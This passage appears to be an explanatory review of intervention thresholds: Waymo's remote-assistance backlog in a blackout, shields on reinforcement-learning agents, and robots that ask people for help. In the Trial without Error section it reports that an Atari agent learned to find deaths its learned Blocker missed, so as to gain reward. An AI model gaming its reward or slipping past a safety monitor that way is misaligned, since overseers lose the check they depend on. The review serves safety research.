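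Waymo's later account supports this diagnosis, since the cars could usually cross a dark junction but the company couldn't respond to their requests for help fast enough. It also suggests that suspending service works slowly. Reports to the city peaked after 5:55 p.m., when Waymo had stopped offering rides but still had to clear its cars from streets with dark signals. To prevent most of the blockages, the company would have had to act before the backlog formed.

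### How the backlog grows

An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Twenty remote staff each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If 800 cars each ask once an hour, about 13 requests arrive a minute, and the staff are busy a third of the time. If a blackout makes each car ask every ten minutes, 80 requests arrive a minute. The backlog grows by 40 a minute, so about 200 cars are waiting after five minutes. A new request then takes about five minutes to answer instead of 30 seconds.

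The calculation assumes that requests keep arriving at the full rate, but a stopped car sends no new ones. With that correction, about 160 cars are stopped after five minutes, and the number levels off near 400. The backlog stops growing only because half of the fleet is stopped, and the 400 cars still moving send 40 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer. Each stop then lasts about ten minutes.

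In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Smith argues that handling requests in a poor order can make delays in a real queue longer than a shortage of staff alone would. Smith points out that some of the stalled cars were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first.

In hospitals, too many alarms reduce r because nurses respond late or not at all. A backlog of confirmation requests instead mainly raises C, the loss from a false positive. The waiting car still avoids a dangerous crossing because it stays where it is, but its pause now lasts minutes and may hold up an ambulance. By the break-even rule, a car should then send a confirmation request only at a higher probability of harm. Its software can't make that adjustment without data on how many other cars are waiting.

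### When every car asks for the same reason

Data from ordinary days would not have revealed the danger. If the 800 cars request help independently, the number of requests in a minute stays close to 13 and exceeds 40 only about once in 2,000 years, so twenty staff would seem more than enough. A blackout gives all the cars the same reason to request help, so their requests are no longer independent and exceed 40 in a minute on the first evening. A threshold tuned on ordinary days relies on that independence. Some robot experiments limit how many questions each robot can ask, but a limit chosen for one robot at a time has the same weakness if a shared cause makes them all ask at once.

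Waymo's blog post says that the company introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Scale is part of the reason they worked then, because a pause that is safe for one car can become dangerous when hundreds of cars pause together. In the invented example, a fleet one-tenth the size with one-tenth of the staff would be just as overloaded, but it would leave about 40 cars standing in the road instead of 400.

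Blackouts are also foreseeable. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that "California loses power all the time." Waymo could have tested its staffing against a simulated blackout, in which every car in a district encounters dark traffic lights at once. Koopman suggested holding mock disaster drills with city officials.

### Outage information instead of a higher threshold

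By the end of January, Waymo had made two changes relevant to the backlog. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests about dark signals. It also has an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests.

Marking a region reduces requests for help only in that region, while raising the threshold would reduce them everywhere, including at a single dark signal on an ordinary day, when a request may be justified. Suppose that one signal in 1,000 is normally dark and that the software mistakes one working signal in 10,000 for a dark one. When it classifies a signal as dark, there is about a 9% chance that the signal is really working and that the cross traffic has a green light. In a district where nine signals in ten are dark, the chance is about 1 in 90,000. The car no longer needs to ask for help there, even with the same camera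 image and the same threshold, because the base rate is different, as it was between the groups of people taking HIV tests that Swets and colleagues described.

These numbers are invented, and outage information resolves only one of the car's uncertainties. In the December blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a marker on a map doesn't show what an officer is signalling. Sharing the marker prevents cars from all requesting help at once, but if someone leaves it in place after the power returns, every car in the district will be too likely to treat a working signal as dark.

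The internal alert uses a threshold for the whole fleet. The total number of requests clearly distinguishes a blackout from a single broken signal, which isn't possible from one car's observations. In the invented example, an alert set at more than 30 requests a minute would give a false alarm about once a month and detect the blackout within about a minute. A manager could check each false alarm quickly, so even a low threshold would add little work. The alert helps only if the company responds by adding staff, marking the region or withdrawing cars.

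Other companies describe further safeguards in their replies to Markey. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says it tracks how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available taxis if necessary. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires that an unanswered request not make a truck unsafe. The truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with staff, but a car can still be connected while it waits for a late answer. Neither of the two changes in Waymo's filing sets a time limit after which a waiting car must clear the junction. A time limit would not always help, since a car in a traffic jam may have nowhere to go.

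At the March hearing, Waymo's Sam Cooper said the company had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added. Cooper would not commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" messages into the cars' software. Since 1 July 2026, state law has required operators to staff a hotline that connects emergency crews with a person within 30 seconds.

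### Staff numbers and later stoppages

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. That ratio is out of date, because *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 by August. Waymo expects its staffing to grow more slowly than its mileage, because software improvements have reduced requests per mile.

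The ratio also means little without the request rate. In the invented fleet, one person for every 40 cars was ample when each car requested help once an hour, but far too few when each requested it six times an hour. Markey's office found that all seven companies it questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Waymo plans its staffing from detailed records of requests by city and time of day, which should work well for rush hours but not for an event missing from the records.

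Large groups of Waymo cars have since blocked San Francisco streets for other reasons. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens became stranded in traffic after the Independence Day fireworks, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Small writes that some people were stuck behind the cars for more than three hours. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars caused jams on flooded streets during a storm on 18 November, and that Waymo paused its service. Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before the pause, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. In both events a single cause affected many cars at once, though a shortage of remote staff may have played no part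 in either.

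## Shields that override a learning agent

A needless intervention on a system that is still learning wastes time and deprives the system of a learning signal. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment then changes and returns a number called the reward. Over many attempts, called episodes, the agent adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to earn more total reward. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and it usually learns that an action is disastrous only by trying that action or a similar one. This is harmless in a video game, but a robot that learns this way can break itself or hurt someone.

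A shield is a component that blocks or replaces a learning agent's unsafe actions. Researchers can measure how much these interventions impair learning by training the same kind of agent with and without a shield.

### Before or after the agent

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions at every step, and the agent picks one. A shield placed after the agent lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. The agent can also send this second kind of shield several actions in order of preference, and the shield carries out the first safe one.

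An algorithm builds the shield from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. It treats the two as a game and blocks every action after which the environment could force a violation. In one example, a 100-litre water tank must never overflow. An open valve lets in between one and two litres a second, the outflow can be as low as zero, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it could therefore add six litres, so the shield forbids this when the tank holds more than 93. With mid-range flows, a tank at 95 litres would gain only three, and the block would be a false positive. The shield still blocks the action because its threshold is zero, which means it blocks whenever a violation is possible.

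When a shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn about the action it proposed. The designer can penalize the proposal or credit it with the reward the replacement earned, but the credit gives the agent no reason to stop proposing the action. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that unsafe actions can remain in the final policy under either option, so the shield must stay on after training.

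Shields were tested in grid worlds, a driving simulation, a submarine game and a water tank problem. The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones and usually learned faster. Punishing blocked actions did not always help. In the larger grid world, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best route.

### Permitting some risk

A zero threshold is impractical where almost every action carries some risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield permits an action when

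δ × risk of the action ≤ risk of the safest available action

An action's risk is the probability of a violation within a set number of steps (ten in the experiments) if the agent acts as safely as possible after taking it. The setting δ ranges from 0, where the shield blocks nothing, to 1, where it permits only the safest action. A higher δ therefore means a lower intervention threshold and more interventions.

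Suppose an agent can wait, turn left or turn right. The shield permits any action whose risk is at most the lowest available risk divided by δ.

| Action | Risk | δ = 0.5 (limit 2%) | δ = 0.2 (limit 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1% | Permitted | Permitted |
| Turn left | 4% | Blocked | Permitted |
| Turn right | 20% | Blocked | Blocked |

If the agent gets into a worse position, where the three risks are 20%, 30% and 60%, the limit at δ = 0.5 rises to 40%. The shield now permits a 30% risk, although it blocked a 4% risk before. The advantage is that the agent always has at least one action left, whereas a fixed limit of 5% would leave it with none here.

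The break-even rule shows a weakness in this design. At δ = 0.5, the shield intervenes whenever r is above one-half, however likely the harm is. It therefore replaces the 4% action with the 1% action, which prevents three-quarters of the expected harm (r = 0.75), but doesn't replace the 30% action with the 20% action, where r is one-third. Yet the first replacement prevents 3 violations per 100 uses and the second prevents 10, so if both cost the same, the shield makes the less valuable intervention and skips the more valuable one. When the safest action has no risk, any δ above zero also blocks every action that has some. A threshold on the difference between the two risks would avoid both problems.

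The shield still helped a great deal in the arcade game Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player. Over 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the win rate was 84% with the shield and 4% without it. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the shield raised the win rate only from 1% to 7%, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player. In a simulated warehouse, Jansen and colleagues found that the share of successful runs rose from 16% when the shield covered no crossings to 31% when it covered two and 71% when it covered eight.

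A strict shield can also leave an agent stuck. Jansen and colleagues propose "iterative weakening", which lowers δ by a small amount when the agent stops making progress and restores it once progress resumes. The shield has already stored the risk of each action, so changing δ needs no new calculation. Weakening the shield makes sense under the break-even rule, since a block does more harm when it prolongs a standstill. But an agent may be stuck because a ghost is blocking the corridor, and a weaker shield would then let it take a dangerous action. Jansen and colleagues used iterative weakening in their experiments but did not report how a fixed δ would have done, so the contribution of iterative weakening is unknown.

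### Small risks add up

A shield that judges each action separately does not limit the risk over a whole run. If an agent takes an extra 1% risk at each of 100 decisions, the chance of at least one violation is about 63%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that shields like the one for Pac-Man therefore give no overall guarantee. They also call δ hard to tune.

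They also prove that no shield can both keep total risk within a limit and leave alone every agent that already stays within it. In their example, the limit is 50% and the agent is equally likely to enter either of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one room has an acceptable total risk of 50%, while an agent that would take it in both is certain to fail. The shield has information only about the room the agent has reached, so when an agent chooses the fatal action, the shield can't distinguish the two kinds of agent. It has to block some acceptable agents or let some unacceptable ones through.

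Heck and colleagues tested several compromises. A "pessimistic" shield, which assumes the worst about the rooms it doesn't see, guarantees that the limit is respected, but in practice it permitted the same actions as a zero-threshold shield. An "optimistic" shield tracks the risk taken so far and allows only the safest actions once the allowance is used up. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions but gives a weaker guarantee. A third kind builds up its list of permitted actions from records of what the agent does. It kept the guarantee and was much more permissive than the pessimistic shield, but it can need a great many records.

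Designers therefore need to account for the number of actions when they set a per-action threshold. If one violation ends the activity, a 1% threshold that suits ten decisions may be far too high for a thousand.

### What the blocks cost in learning

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct measurement. Its agents played a two-player version of Snake, in which each snake tries to be first to eat all the apples of its own colour without crashing into itself or the other snake. While the snake moved along a corridor, the shield calculated the collision risk of each possible turn at the next crossing. It permitted only turns with a risk at or below a fixed limit, set at 1% or 50%. If no turn met the limit, it permitted only the safest one.

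Some of the shields were "informed", meaning they penalized the agent 100 points for each action they blocked, the same penalty as for losing a game. During training, every shielded group earned more reward than the unshielded one. An informed agent with the 50% limit did slightly better than an uninformed agent with the 1% limit. Könighofer and colleagues attribute this to the extra information, but the looser limit may explain some of the gain. With the 1% limit, the snake had to leave apples alone whenever there was a slight risk of a collision, so its opponent sometimes finished first.

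The researchers then tested the trained agents with and without a shield, for 1,000 games each. These are the wins of an agent whose rewards encouraged it to cut off the other snake.

| How the agent trained | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield (1% limit) |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% limit | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% limit | 741 | 925 |

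With the shield on, the four agents performed about equally well, and chance could explain the differences between them. Training with a shield therefore did not noticeably hurt performance as long as the shield stayed on. With the shield off, the agent trained under an uninformed shield won 172 fewer games than the agent trained without one. The shield-trained agent had seldom experienced a collision, so it had not learned to avoid them.

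Informing the agent recovered 78 of those 172 wins at the same limit, a cleaner comparison than the one from training. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that agents learn about danger less easily from penalties than from real collisions because a penalty falls on an action that might lead to a crash several moves later. The agent trained with the stricter informed shield also played better unshielded than the one trained with the looser shield, perhaps because the stricter shield blocked more actions and sent more penalties. A low threshold can therefore help an informed agent learn more about danger, even though it reduces the agent's reward during training.

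### Phasing out a shield

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) got a more encouraging result in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. They trained agents on six grid puzzles in which the agent could not see its whole situation, such as reaching an exit while avoiding robots that were often out of view. Some agents had no shield, and some had one throughout. Others had one for the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes, after which the researchers either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that gradually fell from 1 to 0. Each episode could contain at most one violation.

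| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

The figures are averages across the six puzzles. The shield also sped up learning in most of them, because an agent that survives longer has more chances to find the reward. In a maze of traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, while a shielded one reached the exit after about 47. The gain was small in a puzzle where the agent had to evade a faster robot. There, a shielded agent moving at random reached the exit only 8% of the time.

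In Snake, training with a shield made the agent perform worse without one, but in these puzzles even agents whose shield was suddenly switched off committed about half as many violations as agents that never had one. This may be because Könighofer and colleagues removed the shield only for test games, from which the agent did not learn, while Carr and colleagues removed it during training, which gave their agents thousands more episodes to learn from their mistakes.

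The games also differed in how easily an unshielded agent could find a reward. In Snake, it could eat apples from the start and went on to win 870 of 1,000 games. In the puzzles, it often crashed before reaching any reward, so the shield probably helped more by leading it to rewards than it hurt by keeping it from learning from its mistakes. Phasing out the shield lets the agent first learn what earns a reward, then learn from a few of its mistakes while the shield still catches most of them.

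How much a block's effect on learning matters therefore depends on whether the shield will be removed. If it stays on permanently, lost lessons about danger matter little, and the designer mainly has to weigh the reward lost to false positives. If it will be removed, the agent needs some experience of failure. The 27 violations were acceptable in a simulator, but they would be too many where even one can't be undone. Carr and colleagues recommend phasing out a shield when it is overcautious and a violation would be unfortunate rather than critical.

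### Training a blocker from a person's decisions

These shields need a model of the environment that shows which actions are dangerous. Without one, a person can watch the agent and block its mistakes. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this with three Atari games in *Trial without Error* (2017). For about four and a half hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones. The agent received a penalty each time it attempted a catastrophic action. The team then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the researcher's decisions and take over for the rest of training.

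The Blocker scored each action and blocked those above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold, which causes many false positives, and raising it until the agent can learn the game. Starting low suits harm that can't be undone. In Pong and Space Invaders, the supervised agents had no catastrophes and still learned to play well, while unsupervised agents had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

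However, the "catastrophes" in those two games were simple, such as moving the Pong paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. In Road Runner, where the agent was not supposed to lose a life on the first level, the method only reduced deaths, from 5 to 0.1 per 1,000 frames. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of the level and collect more points, so it was rewarded for finding deaths that the Blocker would not recognise. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, which looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The death rate climbed almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled examples and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

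A detector's miss rate can therefore change when the system it guards is learning. Training led the agent toward actions the Blocker missed, so a threshold that had let almost nothing through at first was much less effective later.

In a comparison group, agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but were never blocked did not stop causing them. The Pong agent that had a Blocker still attempted about one catastrophe per 100 games after mastering the game. Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. Once the agent avoided the forbidden zone, it had few recent reminders of the penalty, and the probability that it would choose a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. Attempts became rarer only when the researchers stopped the agent from learning. An agent that keeps learning may therefore need its shield long after it seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

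The method's other limit is human labour. Saunders and colleagues calculate it as

time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or about four and a half hours. That rate of attempts came from an untrained agent. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes might attempt one every 100,000 observations, and the same training set would then take 110 days of watching. Collecting the examples that a detector needs takes longer when the harm is rarer. The researchers estimate at least a year of watching for a game in which the agent takes a long time to reach the dangerous places.

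### Recovery RL and the risk threshold

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) learns the risk from recorded examples instead of a person's live decisions. A program called a safety critic learns to estimate how likely the agent is to cause a violation. Its examples are deliberate violations collected before training, such as a robot arm steering into an obstacle. A task policy pursues the reward, and a recovery policy takes over whenever the critic's estimate for the proposed action exceeds a threshold, ε_risk.

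The estimate discounts distant violations, so one that is k steps away counts as γ^k, where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and a crash is certain without intervention. With γ = 0.8, recovery starts five steps before the crash, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. With γ = 0.5, it starts only one step before. A larger γ warns earlier, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if it is too large, the critic's estimates are high throughout the environment and no longer separate safe states from unsafe ones. Requests for drivers to take over involve the same trade-off between early warning and accuracy.

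The researchers varied ε_risk in a simulated task where a robot arm lifts one block without toppling the others. With γ fixed, violations stayed relatively low and task performance remained good over a range of thresholds. Other methods, which train a single policy with a penalty for violations, were much more sensitive to the size of the penalty. The exact threshold may matter less because the critic's estimate rises steeply near danger, so many thresholds trigger recovery at almost the same moment. The researchers had already tuned both settings for the system, so the result does not show that a designer can pick any threshold for a new task.

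In most of the tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but the intervention failed to prevent the harm. In terms of the break-even rule, the problem was r. A lower threshold might have given the recovery policy more time, but a better recovery policy could help without adding false positives. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the system could call a person at such moments, as some robots do.

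The experiments in Recovery RL also show that how much interventions slow learning depends on what the agent records afterward. When the task policy proposes one action and recovery carries out another, Recovery RL records the outcome under the proposed action, so the policy learns that proposing it leads to a recovery and little progress. Recording the action that took place is the more obvious choice, but it gives the task policy no feedback on its own proposal, so the policy may keep making it. Without the relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task. Changing the records was enough to fix this, so the number of interventions was not the main obstacle to learning in these experiments.

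### Newer shields and their thresholds

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) directly compares thresholds. Agents crossed a slippery grid with lava, either without a shield or with one that permitted a risk of 1% or 0.1%. On average over five runs, agents with either shield earned high reward early in training and committed only a few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava. So adding a shield made much more difference than making its threshold ten times stricter.

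That may be partly because of the grid. The threshold keeps the agent a minimum distance from the lava, and this distance can change only by whole tiles, so quite different thresholds can produce the same or nearly the same shield. Even so, the result is a good reason to check whether fine adjustments alter any decision before putting much effort into them.

The comparison relied on a model from which the shield could calculate the risks. When the shield has to learn its model during training, false positives can persist, because the agent never tries a blocked action and so never shows that it was safe. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) found in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* that with little early data, a standard method of learning the model often classed safe actions as unsafe and prevented exploration the agent needed. They therefore permitted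 untried actions and required stronger evidence before treating two situations as alike. This led to significantly fewer violations than having no shield, but it could not prevent the first violation of an unfamiliar kind.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the opposite approach to missing data. Its shield is designed for the worst environment behaviour consistent with the agent's observations, and permits only policies that still meet a set probability of safety. As data accumulates, it rules out more of the possible behaviours and the shield permits more policies, so the agent can approach the best possible reward. The threshold stays the same, but the number of interventions falls because the evidence improves. This works only if the permitted actions yield the data the shield needs. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement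 Learning* (2026), which also updates its shield during training, describes a trade-off here, since some useful data can be collected only through actions the shield blocks.

A fixed limit also needs a rule for states in which no action meets it. The Snake shield fell back on the safest action. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where agents learn from stored data, the shield permits the action closest to the limit and any others within a set margin of it. The margin is in effect a second threshold that applies only in the most dangerous states, and it deserves as much attention as the first.

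*UniIntervene++* (2026) replaces the fixed rule with a second agent, trained alongside the first, that decides when to intervene, what to do instead and when to hand control back. Earlier systems for training physical robots generally left these decisions to a human operator. In *UniIntervene++*, a person can still take over as a last resort. The paper also describes an earlier method, RLIF, that treats the start of each intervention as a negative reward, much as an informed shield does.

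## Robots that ask a person for help

A robot that runs into trouble can hand control to a person. The person usually knows what to do, but helping takes time, and when one person supervises several robots, each request keeps the others waiting. Robotics researchers have therefore looked for thresholds that fit the amount of attention the person can give. The robot can also record what the person does and learn from it. This is an advantage over shields used in training, which can deprive an agent of a learning signal when they block its actions.

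### Two reasons to ask

In imitation learning, a robot learns a task by copying a person's demonstrations. Small errors can then lead it into situations that the demonstrations did not cover. Having a person watch the robot and step in takes that person's full attention. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which the robot uses two scores to decide when to call for help.

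The first score measures novelty. Hoque and colleagues train five neural networks on different random samples of the demonstrations, and each network outputs a movement at every step. The score is the variance among the five movements, which are similar in familiar situations but tend to differ in unfamiliar ones.

The second score measures risk, because a robot can fail even in a familiar situation. In the main test, for example, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg, which leaves little room for error. Another network estimates the probability that the robot will complete the task from its current position, and the risk is one minus that estimate.

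The robot asks for help when either score exceeds its threshold. After training with both scores, it completed the peg task without help in 73 of 100 attempts. With either score removed, it completed 49.

### Thresholds from a budget

The supervisor chooses how often the robot may ask for help, such as in 1% of steps, and the software sets each threshold at the level that only 1% of the robot's earlier steps exceeded. With 2,000 recorded steps, that is roughly the 20th-highest score. The software recalculates the thresholds after every attempt at the task.

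The budget applies to each score separately, so requests can approach 2% of steps if the two scores flag different moments. In the peg task, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%.

A budget for requests also doesn't limit how long the person stays in control after each one. The figures that Hoque and colleagues report for 10,000 training steps imply that the person took over from ThriftyDAgger 84 times but controlled the robot for 42% of the steps. With HG-DAgger, a comparison method in which a person watched throughout and chose when to step in, the person took over 124 times but controlled the robot for 17% of the steps. The robot trained with HG-DAgger later succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts, compared with 73 for ThriftyDAgger, but it had learned from fewer than half as many steps of human control. Some of ThriftyDAgger's advantage may therefore come from the extra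 data and not from better-timed requests.

### Three robots and a card game

Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. Between requests, the participants played a card-matching memory game as a stand-in for work that needs concentration. A chime told them when a robot needed help, and if several robots asked at once, the requests formed a queue. Participants didn't play the game when using HG-DAgger, because they had to watch all three robots. Each method ran for 350 steps.

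| Method | Takeovers | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Seconds spent controlling robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 365 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 415 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 448 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | No card game | 533 |

SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger ask for help when they predict that the robot's movement would differ too much from the person's. ThriftyDAgger did better than both on every measure in the table.

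Most of the difference in card scores comes from how much time participants had left for the game, not from interruptions breaking their concentration. Sessions with these three methods lasted 610 to 626 seconds on average. For each minute they weren't controlling robots, participants found about 7.6 pairs with ThriftyDAgger and 6.4 with either SafeDAgger or LazyDAgger, even though SafeDAgger interrupted them more than twice as often as LazyDAgger. The interruptions did annoy participants, who rated SafeDAgger as more frustrating than ThriftyDAgger or LazyDAgger and felt that it kept asking for help in very similar situations.

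The study compares whole methods rather than thresholds. SafeDAgger used a threshold its developers recommended, which marked about 20% of situations as unsafe. A higher threshold might have narrowed the gap. Hoque and colleagues set ThriftyDAgger's budget at 1% and left other budgets to future work, so the results don't show whether 1% is a good choice.

### Fixing the budget or fixing the risk

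A designer can fix the accepted risk and let the number of requests vary, rather than setting a budget that keeps requests roughly constant while the risk varies. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) describes KnowNo, a system that does this for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. The user chooses how often the robot should complete its task, and the robot tries to reach that rate with as little help as possible. It relies on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses solved examples to determine how many candidate actions to keep so that the right one is among them with the chosen probability. If more than one candidate remains, the robot asks for help. KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less help than methods without such a guarantee.

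The two approaches behave very differently when danger rises. Suppose a warehouse robot takes 10,000 steps a day, and 1% of them normally carry a risk of failure above 10%. If it asks for help whenever the risk exceeds 10%, it makes 100 requests a day. Then a delivery of unfamiliar boxes raises the share of risky steps to 5%. A robot with a fixed 10% threshold now makes 500 requests a day. A robot with a 1% budget makes extra requests at first, but returns to about 100 a day once its thresholds have adjusted, and takes the other 400 risky steps alone. On a very quiet day, the robot with the budget still asks about the most suspicious 1% of steps, even if none is dangerous.

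Under the break-even rule, the fixed risk level is correct as long as the burden of a request stays the same. But if the supervisor can answer only 150 requests a day, the other 350 wait in a queue and the burden of each request grows, as happened with Waymo's remote staff in the San Francisco blackout. A budget then reserves the supervisor for the riskiest steps but leaves the rest unprotected. A robot that can stop safely could use both a budget for requests and a fixed risk level at which it stops and waits if nobody is free.

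A stricter risk level can also demand much more of a person's attention. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), raising the required success rate for teams of robots from 80% to 90% increased the rate of help requests from 16% to 29% in one configuration and from 1.4% to 8% in another.

### Handing control back

ThriftyDAgger was designed to make human takeovers long. The robot asks for help when its risk is in the top 1% of past values, but it gets control back only when the risk falls below the median and its proposed movement is close to the person's.

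If a robot uses the same threshold to ask for help and to take back control, control can flip back and forth. The person improves the situation until the score is just below the threshold, the robot takes over while it is still close to trouble, and the next small rise in the score makes it ask for help again. A thermostat avoids similar switching by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one.

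In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) compared several ways of handing over control on a real two-armed robot. Their own monitor compares the robot's camera images and planned movements with those from successful runs. It gives control to the operator when either comparison is among the worst 5% of values from a set of expert demonstrations, and returns control to the robot only when both are outside the worst 30%. Each switch also requires two consecutive checks with the same result.

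The robot's test task was to open the lid of a box. For each method, the researchers did ten runs with the box moved by 5 cm so that the robot's grasp would fail, and ten with the box left in place.

| Method | Failures that led to a takeover | Takeovers that were needed | Recoveries after which control returned | Undisturbed runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
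| LazyDAgger | 40% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| RND-DAgger, short wait | 80% | 16% | 0% | 90% |
| RND-DAgger, long wait | 80% | 16% | 75% | 90% |

RND-DAgger uses the same novelty threshold to hand control to the operator and to return it to the robot. Tang and Zhi explain that after the robot regained control, a rise in the novelty score could cross that threshold and send control straight back to the operator. Only about one in six takeovers was needed. A longer wait before the robot regained control made correct returns possible, but needless takeovers remained just as common.

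LazyDAgger has separate thresholds for asking for help and for returning control to the robot, but it still failed because it never returned control. Its score, which measures how much the robot and the person disagree, stayed high while the person was fixing the problem. Separate thresholds therefore help only if the score falls once the danger has passed.

The comparison is limited because Tang and Zhi adapted the other methods to their own robot, and the methods differ in more than their thresholds. Zero interruptions in ten undisturbed runs is also compatible with a true interruption rate as high as 26%.

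Tang and Zhi also had the robot learn from the takeovers. After two rounds of learning on seven tasks, it succeeded in 80% of attempts on average if the automatic method had decided when the operator took and returned control, compared with 69% if a person had decided. The automatic method also used about a third less of the operator's time. Tang and Zhi suggest that people kept control for too long after a recovery, which filled the training data with situations the robot could already handle.

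### The cost of switching

A person who takes over needs a moment to understand the situation, so each change of control has a cost. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) includes this cost in a model of a person and a machine that share one goal. Let D be the expected saving if the person has control from now on instead of the machine. Trying to override the machine incurs a switching cost h, but the override happens only with probability p, since people may be tired or inclined to trust the machine. Trying is better than doing nothing when pD is greater than h. This resembles the break-even rule, with p in place of r.

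The machine can also request the handover, which makes it certain but adds a cost a. The request is worth adding when (1 − p)D is greater than a. An override without a request is therefore the best choice only when

h/p ≤ D ≤ a/(1 − p)

Such values of D exist only if

p ≥ p* = h/(h + a)

A designer should rely on unprompted overrides only if the person's probability of following through is at least p*, their share of the combined switching costs. With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, p* is 0.6. If the person is less reliable than that, the machine should keep control or ask. Asking is worthwhile when D is greater than h + a, which is 0.5 here.

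Banik and Hovakimyan tested their switching policy on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set height, with a simulated person whose p varied between 0.3 and 0.7. The average total cost was 40.5 with their policy, 43.2 with the person always in control and 45.6 with the machine always in control. A simple rule that gave the person control only while the tracking error was above 1.0 had a cost of 55.3, which was higher than never switching.

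Bad timing is a likelier explanation for the simple rule's poor performance than the unnecessary switches Banik and Hovakimyan blame. The rule averaged only 0.92 switches per run, compared with 1.8 for their own policy, and it depends only on the current error, not on which controller would do better from that point. The result shows that a plausible threshold can be worse than none. It is weak evidence about real operators, because no person took part.

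### When there is no time to ask

A humanoid robot's flip lasts one or two seconds, too short for a person to take over. Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, therefore give the robot two automatic fallbacks. It can abandon the flip and try to land on its feet, or it can fall in a way that protects its head and hands. Fifty times a second, their system, VAPS (Viability-Aware Policy Selection), estimates the chance that the robot can continue the flip for another second without falling. If that chance is 20% or less, the robot abandons the flip. It then tries to land on its feet if VAPS estimates more than an 87% chance of success, and otherwise takes the protective fall.

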